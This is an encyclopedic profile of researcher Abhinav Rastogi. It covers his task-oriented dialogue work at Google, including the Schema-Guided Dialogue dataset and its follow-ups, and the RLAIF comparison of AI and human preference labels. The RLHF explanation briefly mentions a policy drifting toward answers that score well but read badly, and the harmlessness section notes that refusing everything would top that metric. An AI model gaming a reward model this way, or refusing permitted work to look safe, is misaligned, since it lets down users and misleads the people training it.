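# Abhinav Rastogi: research on dialogue systems, AI feedback and language-model reasoning

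## Education, career and present role

Abhinav Rastogi is a machine-learning researcher who worked for years at Google, first on task-oriented dialogue, in which a system helps a user complete a task such as booking a table, and later on training language models from human and AI feedback. The main projects of that period are the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset of 2019 and a comparison, first published in 2023, of people and language models as judges of another model's answers. Nearly all of this work was done in teams, and the papers have between two and several hundred authors.

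Biographical detail about Rastogi is scarce. Rastogi's Google Research staff page lists papers from 2019 to 2023 but gives no degree, job title or biography. The career has to be pieced together from paper affiliations, bylines and committee lists.

### Stanford, 2015–2016

The earliest paper in this account, *Efficient Melodic Query Based Audio Search for Hindustani Vocal Compositions* (Ganguli, Rastogi and colleagues, 2015), lists Rastogi in electrical engineering at Stanford University and his four co-authors at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. The team sought a faster way to find a song's refrain in recordings of North Indian classical concerts. Because singers stretch and bend the refrain each time it returns, the usual method warps the pitch curve of the query against every part of the recording, at 50 pitch samples per second. This is accurate but very slow. The team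 converted the pitch curves into short strings of symbols and used string matching instead. On 50 concert recordings, this came close to the accuracy of the slow method with orders of magnitude less computation.

A year later Rastogi was third of six authors on *A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding* (Bowman, Gauthier and colleagues, 2016), this time affiliated with both Stanford Electrical Engineering and the Stanford AI Lab. Neural networks that follow a sentence's grammatical tree are hard to run on many sentences at once, because every sentence has a different tree. The paper's model, SPINN, reads from left to right and at each step either puts the next word on a stack or merges the top two items into one, which turns any tree over N words into a sequence of 2N − 1 steps. It ran about 25 times faster than a standard tree-structured network, though it used a graphics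 chip while the older network used an ordinary processor. It was also better than other sentence encoders at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Samuel Bowman and Jon Gauthier co-led that project. In *Hybrid tree-sequence neural networks with SPINN*, Gauthier (2016) describes more than a year of development at Stanford, thanks Rastogi and Raghav Gupta as collaborators, and names Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts as the advisors.

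Neither paper lists a degree for Rastogi. Google Research's *Raghav Gupta* lists a bachelor's degree from IIT Bombay (2015) and a master's from Stanford (2017), both in computer science, but these are Gupta's degrees and are easily misattributed to Rastogi. Rastogi's 2015 co-authors make a connection with IIT Bombay likely, but co-authorship is not evidence of a degree.

The Rastogi who studied at Stanford is very probably the later Google researcher. Google's publication site lists the music paper by Ganguli and colleagues, which would be odd unless one of its authors had joined the company. Gupta was also Rastogi's co-author on both the SPINN paper and a long run of Google papers.

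### Google

Rastogi's dialogue work begins in 2017 with a paper written with Dilek Hakkani-Tür and Larry Heck, listed in the computer-science bibliography dblp (*Abhinav Rastogi*). Its subject is dialogue state tracking, which means working out after each turn what the user wants and which details the user has given. The new subject and co-authors suggest that Rastogi had moved to Google by then. The committee list in EasyChair's *WCIS 2019* places Rastogi at "Google AI" in July 2019, and *Introducing the Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset for Conversational Assistants* (Rastogi and Khaitan, 2019), published that October, lists Rastogi in its byline as a "Software Engineer" at Google Research.

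By 2024 the label had changed to "Google DeepMind", which appears in the footer of the slides for *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The footer covers the whole team of eleven and does not list individual affiliations. The new label does not necessarily mean a new job, because Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind in 2023 and many researchers' affiliations changed while their jobs stayed the same.

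The co-authors say more about how the work developed than the labels do. The years below come from dblp and count preprints.

| Co-author | Joint papers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Raghav Gupta | 2016–2025 | SPINN, dialogue, training on preferences |
| Dilek Hakkani-Tür | 2017–2019 | Language understanding, dialogue state tracking |
| Xiaoxue Zang | 2019–2021 | Dialogue datasets, models of user interfaces |
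| Srinivas Sunkara | 2019–2022 | Dialogue datasets, user interfaces, tracking what a conversation refers to |
| Harrison Lee | 2021–2024 | Robustness of dialogue systems, AI feedback |
| Samrat Phatale | 2023–2025 | Conversational recommendation, AI feedback, mathematical reasoning |

(Hakkani-Tür's name also stands with Rastogi's on a 2020 overview of a dialogue competition, but so do 36 others.)

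Rastogi stayed on the same team when his research subject changed in 2023, and much of the dialogue group took up the new subject with him. In May of that year, he, Gupta, Lee and Phatale contributed to a paper on systems that recommend products in conversation. By September, Rastogi, Lee and Phatale had released a paper on AI feedback.

Rastogi also served on the committee of the first Workshop on Conversational Interaction Systems, held in Paris in July 2019, with Chandra Khatri and Alexandros Papangelis of Uber AI and Rahul Goel of Amazon. According to the ACL Anthology's author page, *Abhinav Rastogi*, Rastogi then co-edited the proceedings of the fourth Workshop on NLP for Conversational AI, held in Dublin in May 2022, and of the sixth in 2024. Rastogi also contributed to the Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a recurring competition in which research groups work on the same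 dialogue problems. DSTC's *Call for IEEE/ACM TASLP Special Issue Papers* lists Rastogi, "Google Research, USA", as a guest editor of the journal issue on the eighth challenge, and Rastogi was later an author of the eleventh challenge's track on spoken dialogue.

### What the order of names means

Rastogi's name appears at or near the front of two very large papers because their contributors are listed alphabetically by first name, so its position is not evidence of leadership. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), the paper behind the language-model benchmark BIG-bench, has hundreds of authors, starting with Aarohi Srivastava, Abhinav Rastogi and Abhishek Rao. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral AI, lists an Abhinav Rastogi first for the same reason. The report lists its 19 core contributors separately, so inclusion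 in that group is some evidence of that person's role in the work.

On smaller machine-learning papers, the first author is usually whoever did the largest share of the work. Rastogi is listed first on a 2018 paper with Gupta and Hakkani-Tür about language understanding and state tracking, and on the Schema-Guided Dialogue paper. Neither lists names alphabetically, by first name or surname. From 2023 Rastogi is often listed last, as on the first version of the AI-feedback paper and on work about mathematical reasoning in 2024. The last author is often a senior researcher who guided the project. Not every paper follows this convention, but the shift from first to last is consistent with a move from building systems to supervising others who built them.

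### Namesakes and the present role

The dblp entry for Abhinav Rastogi lists two publications that are probably by other people of the same name. One is a 2004 article on secure coding, written with Russell L. Jones eleven years before the Stanford music paper and in an unrelated field. The other is a 2015 conference paper on a war-zone simulator, from the same year as the music paper but with different co-authors and an unrelated subject.

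Rastogi's present employer is uncertain because it is unclear whether the Google researcher and the Abhinav Rastogi on Mistral's papers are the same person. The csauthors entry *Abhinav Rastogi* lists both the Google dialogue papers and two Mistral reports, *Magistral* (June 2025) and *Voxtral* (July 2025). But it also includes the secure-coding article and the war-zone simulator, the same two doubtful items as in dblp. The entry has therefore probably merged three people's work already, which makes it poor evidence that the Mistral papers belong to the Google researcher. The *Abhinav Rastogi* profile on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, doesn't settle the question either, because it links to the Google papers but names no organisation.

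Rastogi's move from Google to Mistral is plausible, perhaps likely, but unconfirmed. His last papers with Google colleagues appeared at conferences between February and April 2025, and the Mistral papers start in June. *Magistral* is about reinforcement learning for reasoning, which is close to his Google group's earlier work. The last dated affiliation that clearly belongs to the Google researcher is Google DeepMind, in 2024.

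### Task-oriented dialogue and RLHF

Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards scalable multi-domain conversational agents*, illustrate task-oriented dialogue with a restaurant booking. A user asks for a table at the restaurant Cascal at 6 pm today. The request fills three slots, which are pieces of information the task needs: the restaurant, the time and the date. The number of people is missing, so the system asks for it. The system also queries the restaurant service, using a fixed format with a place for each slot value, to find out whether a table is free.

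At every turn, the system has to update its record of the slots, choose between asking, querying and answering, and put the reply into words. Mistakes carry forward, so if the system records 6 am instead of 6 pm, it will search for a table at the wrong time, however fluent its sentences are. Researchers can count such mistakes easily because each slot has a right value to compare with. At the scale of a product like Google Assistant, the number of services makes the problem hard. Rastogi and Khaitan point out that an assistant has to work with a large and growing set of services, often with overlapping functions.

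Many other tasks have no slots to check. Two summaries of the same article can both be accurate while one is plainly better, and no fixed rule can identify the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements of which output is better to train a model in three stages.

It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a language model on example answers. The resulting model can do the task, but only by imitating the examples.

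Next, the SFT model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which of two they prefer. Each such judgement is a preference label. The labels train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

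If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the labels as well as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this goes wrong: the reward model is only an imperfect copy of human taste, and the policy can drift towards answers that score well and read badly. The usual remedy is to maximise the average of

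r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π_SFT(y | x) is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets how much drifting away costs. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started. With a small one it can chase the score.

People supply preference labels in the middle of this procedure. In the diagram that Lee and colleagues showed at ICML, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces those people with an off-the-shelf language model and keeps the same path from SFT model to reward model to trained policy.

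## The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset and the work built on it

An assistant has to work with many services, several of which may do the same job but represent information differently. One flight service might have a slot for the number of stops, while another records only whether the flight is direct. The assistant then has to turn a request for a non-stop flight into "0" for the first service and "true" for the second. Services also change, and some come with little or no training data.

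Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2020), in *Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking Task at DSTC8*, explain why a master list of slots for every service to adopt works badly. Each assistant would have its own list, so a service working with several assistants would have to fit several lists, or someone would have to write and maintain code to translate between them. It is also hard to draw up a list in advance that covers every use.

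### New values, but not new slots

Rastogi's first papers on dialogue addressed a smaller part of the problem. Earlier trackers gave a probability to every value on a fixed list, but nobody can list all possible times, or films that have not come out yet. The tracker in *Scalable Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (Rastogi, Hakkani-Tür and Heck, 2017) considers only values that have come up in the conversation, and keeps a small set of candidates for each slot. It adds any value from the latest exchange, fills the remaining places with the best-scoring earlier candidates, and then scores them all again, along with "no preference" and "not given yet". If the system offers 6 pm and the user asks for 7 pm, the tracker can choose between the two times even if neither occurred in training.

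The team tried this on simulated restaurant and movie dialogues in which 43% to 46% of the test values were new. The best trackers trained on one dataset alone got every slot right in about 94% of turns for restaurants and 97% for movies. But a tracker with hand-written rules reached 87% and 97%, so these conversations were fairly easy.

Rastogi, Gupta and Hakkani-Tur (2018), in *Multi-task learning for Joint Language Understanding and Dialogue State Tracking*, then trained one network both to find the values in a sentence and to track them. It finds values by giving each word a label from a fixed list, which has two labels per slot. The network can use the existing restaurant label for a new restaurant name, but adding a new slot still means changing the model and retraining it, because the list has no labels for that slot.

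### The schema as input

In 2019 Rastogi, Zang and colleagues removed the fixed list. Under their schema-guided method, the model receives the service's schema as input, together with the conversation. The schema lists the service's intents (the tasks it can do) and its slots, with a description of each in ordinary language. Here is a small invented one for a restaurant service:

| Element | Name | Description | Details |
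|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | BookTable | Reserve a table at a restaurant | Requires place, when and covers |
| Slot | place | Name of the restaurant | Any text |
| Slot | when | Time of the reservation | Any text |
| Slot | covers | Number of people at the table | 1 to 8 |
| Slot | terrace | Whether the table is outdoors | Yes or no |

The model first uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each description into a vector. At every turn it does the same with the user's latest sentence and the system's sentence just before it. Small networks then compare the sentences with each slot and choose whether to leave the slot as it was, record "no preference" or give it a new value. If the slot has a list of allowed values, the model picks one. Otherwise it finds where the value begins and ends in the two sentences and copies it.

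Suppose the user starts with "Can you get me a table for four at Marlow's?" The model selects BookTable, copies the restaurant's name and picks 4 for `covers`. A required slot, `when`, is still empty, so the system asks for a time. The user answers, "Half past seven, outside if possible," which fills two more slots. The restaurant has no outdoor table until later, so the system offers 8 pm, and the user replies, "That works, but there will be five of us now." The reply contains no time, so the model has to copy "8 pm" from the system's offer and also change `covers` to 5.

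| Slot | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| place | Marlow's | Marlow's | Marlow's |
| when | (empty) | half past seven | 8 pm |
| covers | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| terrace | (empty) | yes | yes |

The model predicts only the changes at each turn, so "Marlow's" stays in the table without anyone repeating it. For the slot `covers`, restaurant jargon for diners, the model uses the description "Number of people at the table", not the slot name.

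A competing service might call the same slot `party_size` and have no slot for outdoor tables. The same model, with the same weights, can serve both because no part of it is specific to one service. In principle, a developer can add a third service by writing a schema, without collecting conversations or retraining the model. How well this works depends on how well the model handles descriptions that were not in its training data.

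### How the team made the dataset

The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) was built to test this. Its training set has 16,142 dialogues over 16 domains (areas such as hotels, buses and banking) and 26 services. Including the development and test sets, SGD covers 20 domains and 45 services. MultiWOZ, an earlier dataset in which one crowd worker plays the user and another the assistant, has 8,438 training dialogues in seven domains. SGD also has 214 slots, compared with 24 in MultiWOZ.

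SGD's conversations started as simulations. Zang and colleagues wrote working imitations of the 45 services and filled them mostly with real data, such as restaurants and films, from the database Freebase. Two programs, one acting as the user and one as the assistant, then produced an outline of each conversation. The user program began with a list of up to five intents, such as finding a restaurant, booking a table and ordering a taxi there. Templates turned each step of the outline into a stiff sentence, and a crowd worker rewrote the whole dialogue to make it sound natural. Workers had to repeat the slot values exactly so that a simple text search could find them.

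The main benefit of this procedure is clean labels. The simulator already has the correct state at each turn, so no one has to annotate it by hand. By contrast, an earlier study had found annotation errors in 40% of MultiWOZ's turns. The drawback is that the simulated users can only do what the simulator allows. The team modelled the simulator's conversations on existing datasets to keep them realistic, but did not directly compare the results with conversations between people.

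The team left some services out of the training data to test zero-shot performance, which is how well a model handles services it wasn't trained on. Of the 21 services in the test set, 15 are unseen, and 77% of test turns involve at least one of them. The messaging, payment and train services are the harder ones because their domains never occur in training. For an unseen restaurant service, only the schema is new, since the model has already trained on a different restaurant service.

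### Joint goal accuracy and the DSTC8 challenge

The main score is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot value is right. It is a strict measure. If a tracker gets each of five slots right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, all five will be right at only 77% of turns. An early mistake also counts again at every later turn until it is corrected.

SGD's version of the metric is more lenient than the usual one in two ways. It scores only the services in use at each turn, so a mistake about a hotel doesn't lower the score for a later taxi ride. It also gives partial credit for free-text slot values that are nearly right. Scores on SGD and on older datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

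Google released a baseline model with the dataset and made the task part of the eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC8), where 25 teams took part. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| System | All services | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's baseline | 25.4 | 41.3 | 20.0 |
| 1st team | 86.5 | 92.4 | 84.6 |
| 2nd team | 77.3 | 90.1 | 73.0 |
| 6th team | 69.5 | 92.0 | 61.9 |

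The baseline identified the user's intent with 90.6% accuracy. It was weaker at predicting slot values, especially for services whose values had not appeared in training. In the rental-car domain, it predicted the full dialogue state correctly at fewer than 9% of turns. Only three of the 25 teams scored below the baseline.

The sixth-placed team did almost as well as the winners on seen services. The winners' lead came from unseen services, which the dataset was meant to test. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2019), at the Chinese insurer Ping An Life, described the winning system in *An End-to-End Dialogue State Tracking System with Machine Reading Comprehension*. It used one model for free-text slots and another for slots with a list of values. It read the whole conversation, while the baseline read only the last two sentences and so could not fill in a taxi's destination with an address mentioned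 much earlier. The team also made extra training data by translating sentences into Chinese and back. In their overview of the challenge, Rastogi and colleagues said this was probably one of the main reasons for the winning margin.

### Rewording the schema

Two years later, Rastogi and several Google colleagues published evidence that the 84.6% accuracy on SGD's unseen services made the problem look closer to solved than it was. In *SGD-X*, Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2021) noted that a small group of people had written all the schemas in much the same style. Schemas written by real developers would vary more. In SGD, every description of a yes/no slot began with "Boolean flag" or "Whether", and 65% of slot names and 71% of intent names in the "unseen" test schemas also occurred in the training schemas.

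The team asked more than 400 crowd workers to rewrite the schemas but left the conversations unchanged. Workers writing a new name for a slot saw only its description, and those writing a new description usually saw only the name. The team checked the answers by hand and produced five new versions of each of the 45 schemas, ordered from most to least similar to the original.

They then tested two strong trackers, SGP-DST and T5DST, that had been trained on the original schemas. SGP-DST's joint goal accuracy fell from 60.5% on the original schemas to an average of 49.9% over the five versions, and T5DST's fell from 72.6% to 64.0%. The published score for SGP-DST was 72.2%, but the team could not reproduce it. SGP-DST lost most on services it had trained on, dropping from 80.1% to 60.7%. It had apparently learned the exact wording of their schemas, so a developer could have broken a working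 service just by tidying up a description.

When the team added schemas that Google Translate had translated into Mandarin, Korean or Japanese and back to the training data, the scores on the reworded schemas rose to 54.1% and 70.8%. Adding the crowd workers' versions of the training schemas raised the scores to 66.2% and 73.3%. For the seen services, these versions had the same wordings as the test, and the team treated the resulting scores as a rough upper limit.

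### Descriptions, examples and programs

*Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), which Rastogi also co-authored, introduced D3ST, a tracker designed to make it harder for a model to memorise names. D3ST reads a numbered list of slot and intent descriptions followed by the whole conversation, and outputs numbers and values. If "Name of the restaurant" is number 0 in the list, the output for the first turn at Marlow's includes "0: Marlow's". The numbering changes at random between training examples, so the model has to read the list to know what 0 means. D3ST also outputs all the filled slots in one pass, whereas many earlier trackers had to run once per slot.

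The 11-billion-parameter version of D3ST scored 86.4% on SGD, level with the DSTC8 winner, which used a far smaller model but also extra training data and hand-written rules. The smaller versions of D3ST scored 72.9% and 80.0%, so the model's size accounted for much of the result.

The more informative experiment changed what the model had to read. The team trained the largest model with full descriptions, with only the short slot names, and with those names scrambled into random strings:

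| Text for each slot and intent | SGD | MultiWOZ 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | 86.4 | 75.9 |
| Short name | 79.7 | 75.4 |
| Random string | 64.8 | 73.6 |

MultiWOZ has the same slots in training and testing, so a model can learn what each random string stands for and lose very little. On SGD it loses more than 21 points, because an unfamiliar string is no help with an unfamiliar service. This is good evidence that the descriptions were doing the work the 2019 paper had intended for them. (Rastogi also co-wrote MultiWOZ 2.2, a corrected release of 2020 and, according to *Span-Selective Linear Attention Transformers for Effective and Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking* (2023), the only version with a schema that fully matches its slots.)

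Two more papers from the group, both from 2022, changed what the developer has to supply. "Show, Don't Tell" replaced the descriptions with a short example dialogue whose slot values are marked, which the team found worked better. AnyTOD went beyond tracking and also chose what the system does next. The developer writes the rules of the task as a program, a language model tracks what has happened in the conversation, and the program uses this to recommend the next step.

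### Tool use by present-day language models

These outdated scores come from models that needed further training on thousands of labelled dialogues before they could fill in slots. Today's language models routinely call outside tools based on a written description, without such training.

*The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) compares SGD with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common standard for connecting AI applications to services. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 so that developers would not have to connect every application to every service separately. Linking 20 applications to 50 services could take 1,000 separate connections, but a shared standard reduces this to 70. Under MCP, an application requests a list of a service's tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification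 of its inputs. The language model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, the application sends the call, and the service returns a result.

MCP closely matches SGD. The made-up BookTable intent would be a tool, its required slots would be required inputs, and the descriptions would do the same job as in SGD. Schlapbach says the two systems express one principle and that MCP realises SGD's original goal. This resemblance is not evidence that MCP's designers took anything from the dataset.

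Schlapbach also finds that neither makes proper use of information about how a tool can fail or which tools depend on others. These gaps matter more for agents than they did for SGD's assistants, because an agent may need a long series of calls, each using the results of the last. An agent's state includes tool outputs, past errors and revised plans as well as slot values.

Testing has changed accordingly. SGD is still used as a benchmark, for example in *DarwinTOD* (2026), a paper on dialogue systems that keep improving themselves. But the conversations in an SGD test are already written, so if a tracker records the wrong time, the rest of the conversation doesn't change. MCP-Universe, a newer benchmark that Schlapbach describes, connects a model to 11 real MCP servers and gives it tasks in areas such as navigation, financial analysis and managing code repositories. It grades models by running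 their actions on those servers.

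## RLAIF: replacing human preference labels with a model's

Preference labels from people are slow and expensive to collect. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could supply the labels instead, and whether a policy trained on them would be as good as one trained on human labels.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had already introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022), when they trained an assistant without any human labels for harmful answers. A model judged harmlessness by a short list of written principles, while people still judged helpfulness. Bai's team did not compare human and AI labels on the same task, so it was still unclear whether AI labels could replace human ones.

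Harrison Lee is the first author of the Google paper, and Rastogi is one of its eleven authors. The first version, from September 2023, had eight authors and covered only summarization. The final version, presented at ICML in 2024, adds two dialogue tasks, experiments with a much smaller labeller, and a variant called direct RLAIF that needs no reward model.

### How the labeller judges a pair

In most of the experiments, the labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a 2023 Google language model, with no special training for labelling. The prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and the text with two candidate answers. It ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the expected next token is 1 or 2. The short instructions are only to choose the better summary, while the long ones give detailed rating guidelines, with definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

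The labeller can also reason before giving its preference, which takes two calls to the model. In the first, the prompt ends with a request to explain which summary is better. The second repeats the prompt, adds the model's explanation, and ends with a request for the preference.

The team reads the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.14, with the rest spread over other tokens, the first answer gets 0.8 and the second 0.2. These scores form a soft label, which preserves how close the decision was.

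The order of the answers affects which one the model prefers. When the team swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The much smaller PaLM 2 XS did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. The team therefore asks about every pair in both orders and averages the results. Suppose the labeller gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The label for A is then (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65, and B gets 0.35. If coming first always adds 0.15 to an answer's probability and coming second subtracts 0.15, averaging removes the bias exactly. A labeller that responded only to position would give each answer an average of 0.5, which favours neither but provides no information about which is better.

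The method still needed some human labels, at least for choosing the prompts. The team compared the model's labels with human ones on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. For summarization, a prompt with long instructions and reasoning produced labels that matched the human ones 78.0% of the time, versus 76.1% for the plainest prompt. Reasoning also helped slightly on helpfulness (69.1%), but the best prompt for harmlessness used two worked examples and no reasoning (72.1%).

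### From soft labels to a reward

The reward model learns from these labels much as it would from human ones. For a pair in which A has the label p, let q = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) be the reward model's own probability that A is better. The loss is

L = −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q).

With an ordinary human label, p is 1 or 0, and the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart. With p = 0.65, the loss is lowest at q = 0.65, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.62 between the scores. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.83, higher than the 0.69 for no gap. The reward model therefore learns to separate the answers only slightly when the labeller's preference is close to even. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

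Direct RLAIF skips the reward model. During training, the labeller reads each new answer and rates it from 1 to 10, and the team again uses the probabilities of all the possible ratings:

s = Σ i · P(i | x, y), for i from 1 to 10.

If the labeller assigns a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1. The team rescales this to lie between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward. A reward model learns from a fixed set of older answers, so it may score inaccurately the new kinds of answer that a policy produces during training. Direct RLAIF avoids that problem but must call the labeller for every answer. This takes a lot of compute with a large labeller, so the team used PaLM 2 XS.

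### Results

Every policy in the study started from PaLM 2 XS. For RLHF, the team used human labels from public datasets: OpenAI's 92,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, and Anthropic's two sets of assistant conversations, each with over 40,000 training examples. For RLAIF, PaLM 2 Large labelled the pairs instead.

Human raters then ranked answers from the different policies without ties. There were about 2,000 rating tasks in all, with three raters for each. The RL-trained policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, and raters may favour length, so the team also estimated what the win rates would be if the answers were equally long. These are the results in per cent:

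| Comparison | Summarization | Adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF are not statistically significant, except in harmless dialogue, where raters judged 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model. Raters marked each of these answers separately as harmless or harmful because many pairs were equally safe.

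The team also tried PaLM 2 XS, which was the same size as the policy, as the labeller for summarization. Its labels matched human ones only 62.7% of the time, but raters still preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time. Adjusted for length, the figure was 59%, the same as with PaLM 2 Large. Better labels apparently made little difference here. In another experiment, though, changing only the labelling prompt raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the policy trained on the better labels 59% of the time. Both experiments compared very few policies, so it is still unclear how good the labels need to be.

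Direct RLAIF did best on summarization. Raters preferred its summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time, and to those of the policy trained with the same-size labeller and a reward model 60% of the time. Adjusted for length, these figures were 65% and 56%.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The first figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices for two calls per pair, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. The second uses Google Cloud's rate for human annotators to read 304 words. Neither includes the cost of setting up the labelling or training the annotators, and the prices are out of date, but the gap is elevenfold, so AI labels would still be cheaper even if the estimates were well off.

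### How far the comparison can be trusted

The paper gives stronger evidence that RLAIF works about as well as human feedback on these tasks than that the two work equally well. A difference can be statistically insignificant because it is zero or because the test is too small to detect it. With 500 independent comparisons, for example, a 50% win rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

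In summarization, adjusting for length removes more than half of the lead that RLAIF and RLHF each have over the SFT model. Lee and colleagues note that this adjustment is imperfect because it assumes a simple statistical model of how length affects raters. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method improved meaningfully on the SFT model after they corrected for length.

The harmlessness result is the largest difference in the paper and the hardest to interpret. The harmless rate does not measure whether an answer is useful, so an assistant that refused every request would score 100%. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, a 2025 review, describes later work in which basic RLAIF made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct. Oddly, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with held-out human judgements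 of harmlessness more often than the one trained on AI labels (72.1% against 69.7%), but it produced a less harmless policy. The people who labelled Anthropic's data may have applied different standards from the raters in Google's study.

Combining human and AI labels did not help. A policy trained on both beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone in the same experiment. The team suggested other combinations, such as starting with RLAIF and then refining with human labels, but left them to future work.

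### Would imitation do as well?

A more basic objection is that a strong model might be more useful for writing training answers than for judging another model's answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open-source projects first fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then improved it with feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The gain from the second stage might come simply from using a stronger model.

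They tested this on several open models. They trained one group on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%, and another group only on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. AI feedback usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points over training on GPT-3.5's answers alone, but training on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. Feedback from GPT-4 added little or nothing for models already trained on its answers. The results were similar with Anthropic's Claude as teacher and judge.

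Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that feedback can only reinforce answers that appear in the training pairs, so if a weak model never writes a very good answer, the judge can't choose one. Imitation gives the model good answers from the start. They also note that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, while a model has to process both answers before it can compare them, which may take more compute than writing one.

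This criticism applies to part of Lee and colleagues' result. They trained their SFT model for summarization on summaries written by Reddit users. Raters preferred RLAIF's summaries to the users' summaries 79% of the time, so the baseline was imitating fairly weak examples. The paper doesn't include an obvious further test, fine-tuning PaLM 2 XS on summaries written by PaLM 2 Large.

The comparison between human and AI labels still holds, because both policies started from the same SFT model. Sharma and colleagues had no human labels or human raters, so their experiments do not directly test that comparison. They also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on a fixed set of labelled pairs, whereas Google's policy generated new answers throughout training. They limit their claim accordingly, and say that AI feedback could still work well with good labels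 and a wide enough range of answers. In the version published at NeurIPS, they used the broader name "learning from AI feedback".

Lee and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, but their experiments with small labellers are a partial answer, since a labeller the size of the policy is not a much stronger teacher. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a weak model first learned from some human-labelled pairs and then labelled many more. Training on its feedback matched or beat training on human feedback, and the size of the labeller mattered little. Gains like these are hard to attribute to imitation of a stronger model.

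### AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

AI feedback is now a standard part of training, often in a form closer to direct RLAIF than to the original method. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback grew from a cheap source of preference labels into a general way of judging answers. In newer rubric-based methods, a model grades each answer against a list of criteria, which allows reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can't check the answer.

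Scoring one answer at a time has continued to work well. *AIR* (2025) compared a conventional reward model with a general language model that scored each answer. The reward model got 94.3 on a standard test of reward models and the language model got 84.0, but training on the language model's scores produced policies that were 1.4 points better on average. Lee and colleagues had found something similar with two reward models for summarization, where the one that agreed more with people produced the worse policy.

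Other projects still compare answers, but deal with position bias using fewer calls to the judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt and arranged them in a ring, so that the judge compared each answer only with its two neighbours. That takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair would take 120. Each answer is shown first in one comparison and second in the other, which balances the advantage of position across answers without judging any pair twice. The order can still cause the judge to pick the worse answer in a single comparison.

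People are also still involved in the process. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used carefully checked human labels to guide much larger-scale labelling by language models. In *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), human annotators still ranked the answers, but reward models suggested a ranking first. This saves time, but annotators may be inclined to accept the suggestion.

### Bias in the labels

In the impact statement, the team warns that a labeller's biases could pass into the preferences and that reinforcement learning could amplify them. For high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating the judgements of trained human experts as the gold standard. They also warn that cheaper training makes it easier to build models that produce misinformation or abuse, and they recommend controlling access to powerful models. The statement is a joint text, so it is not evidence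 of Rastogi's personal views.

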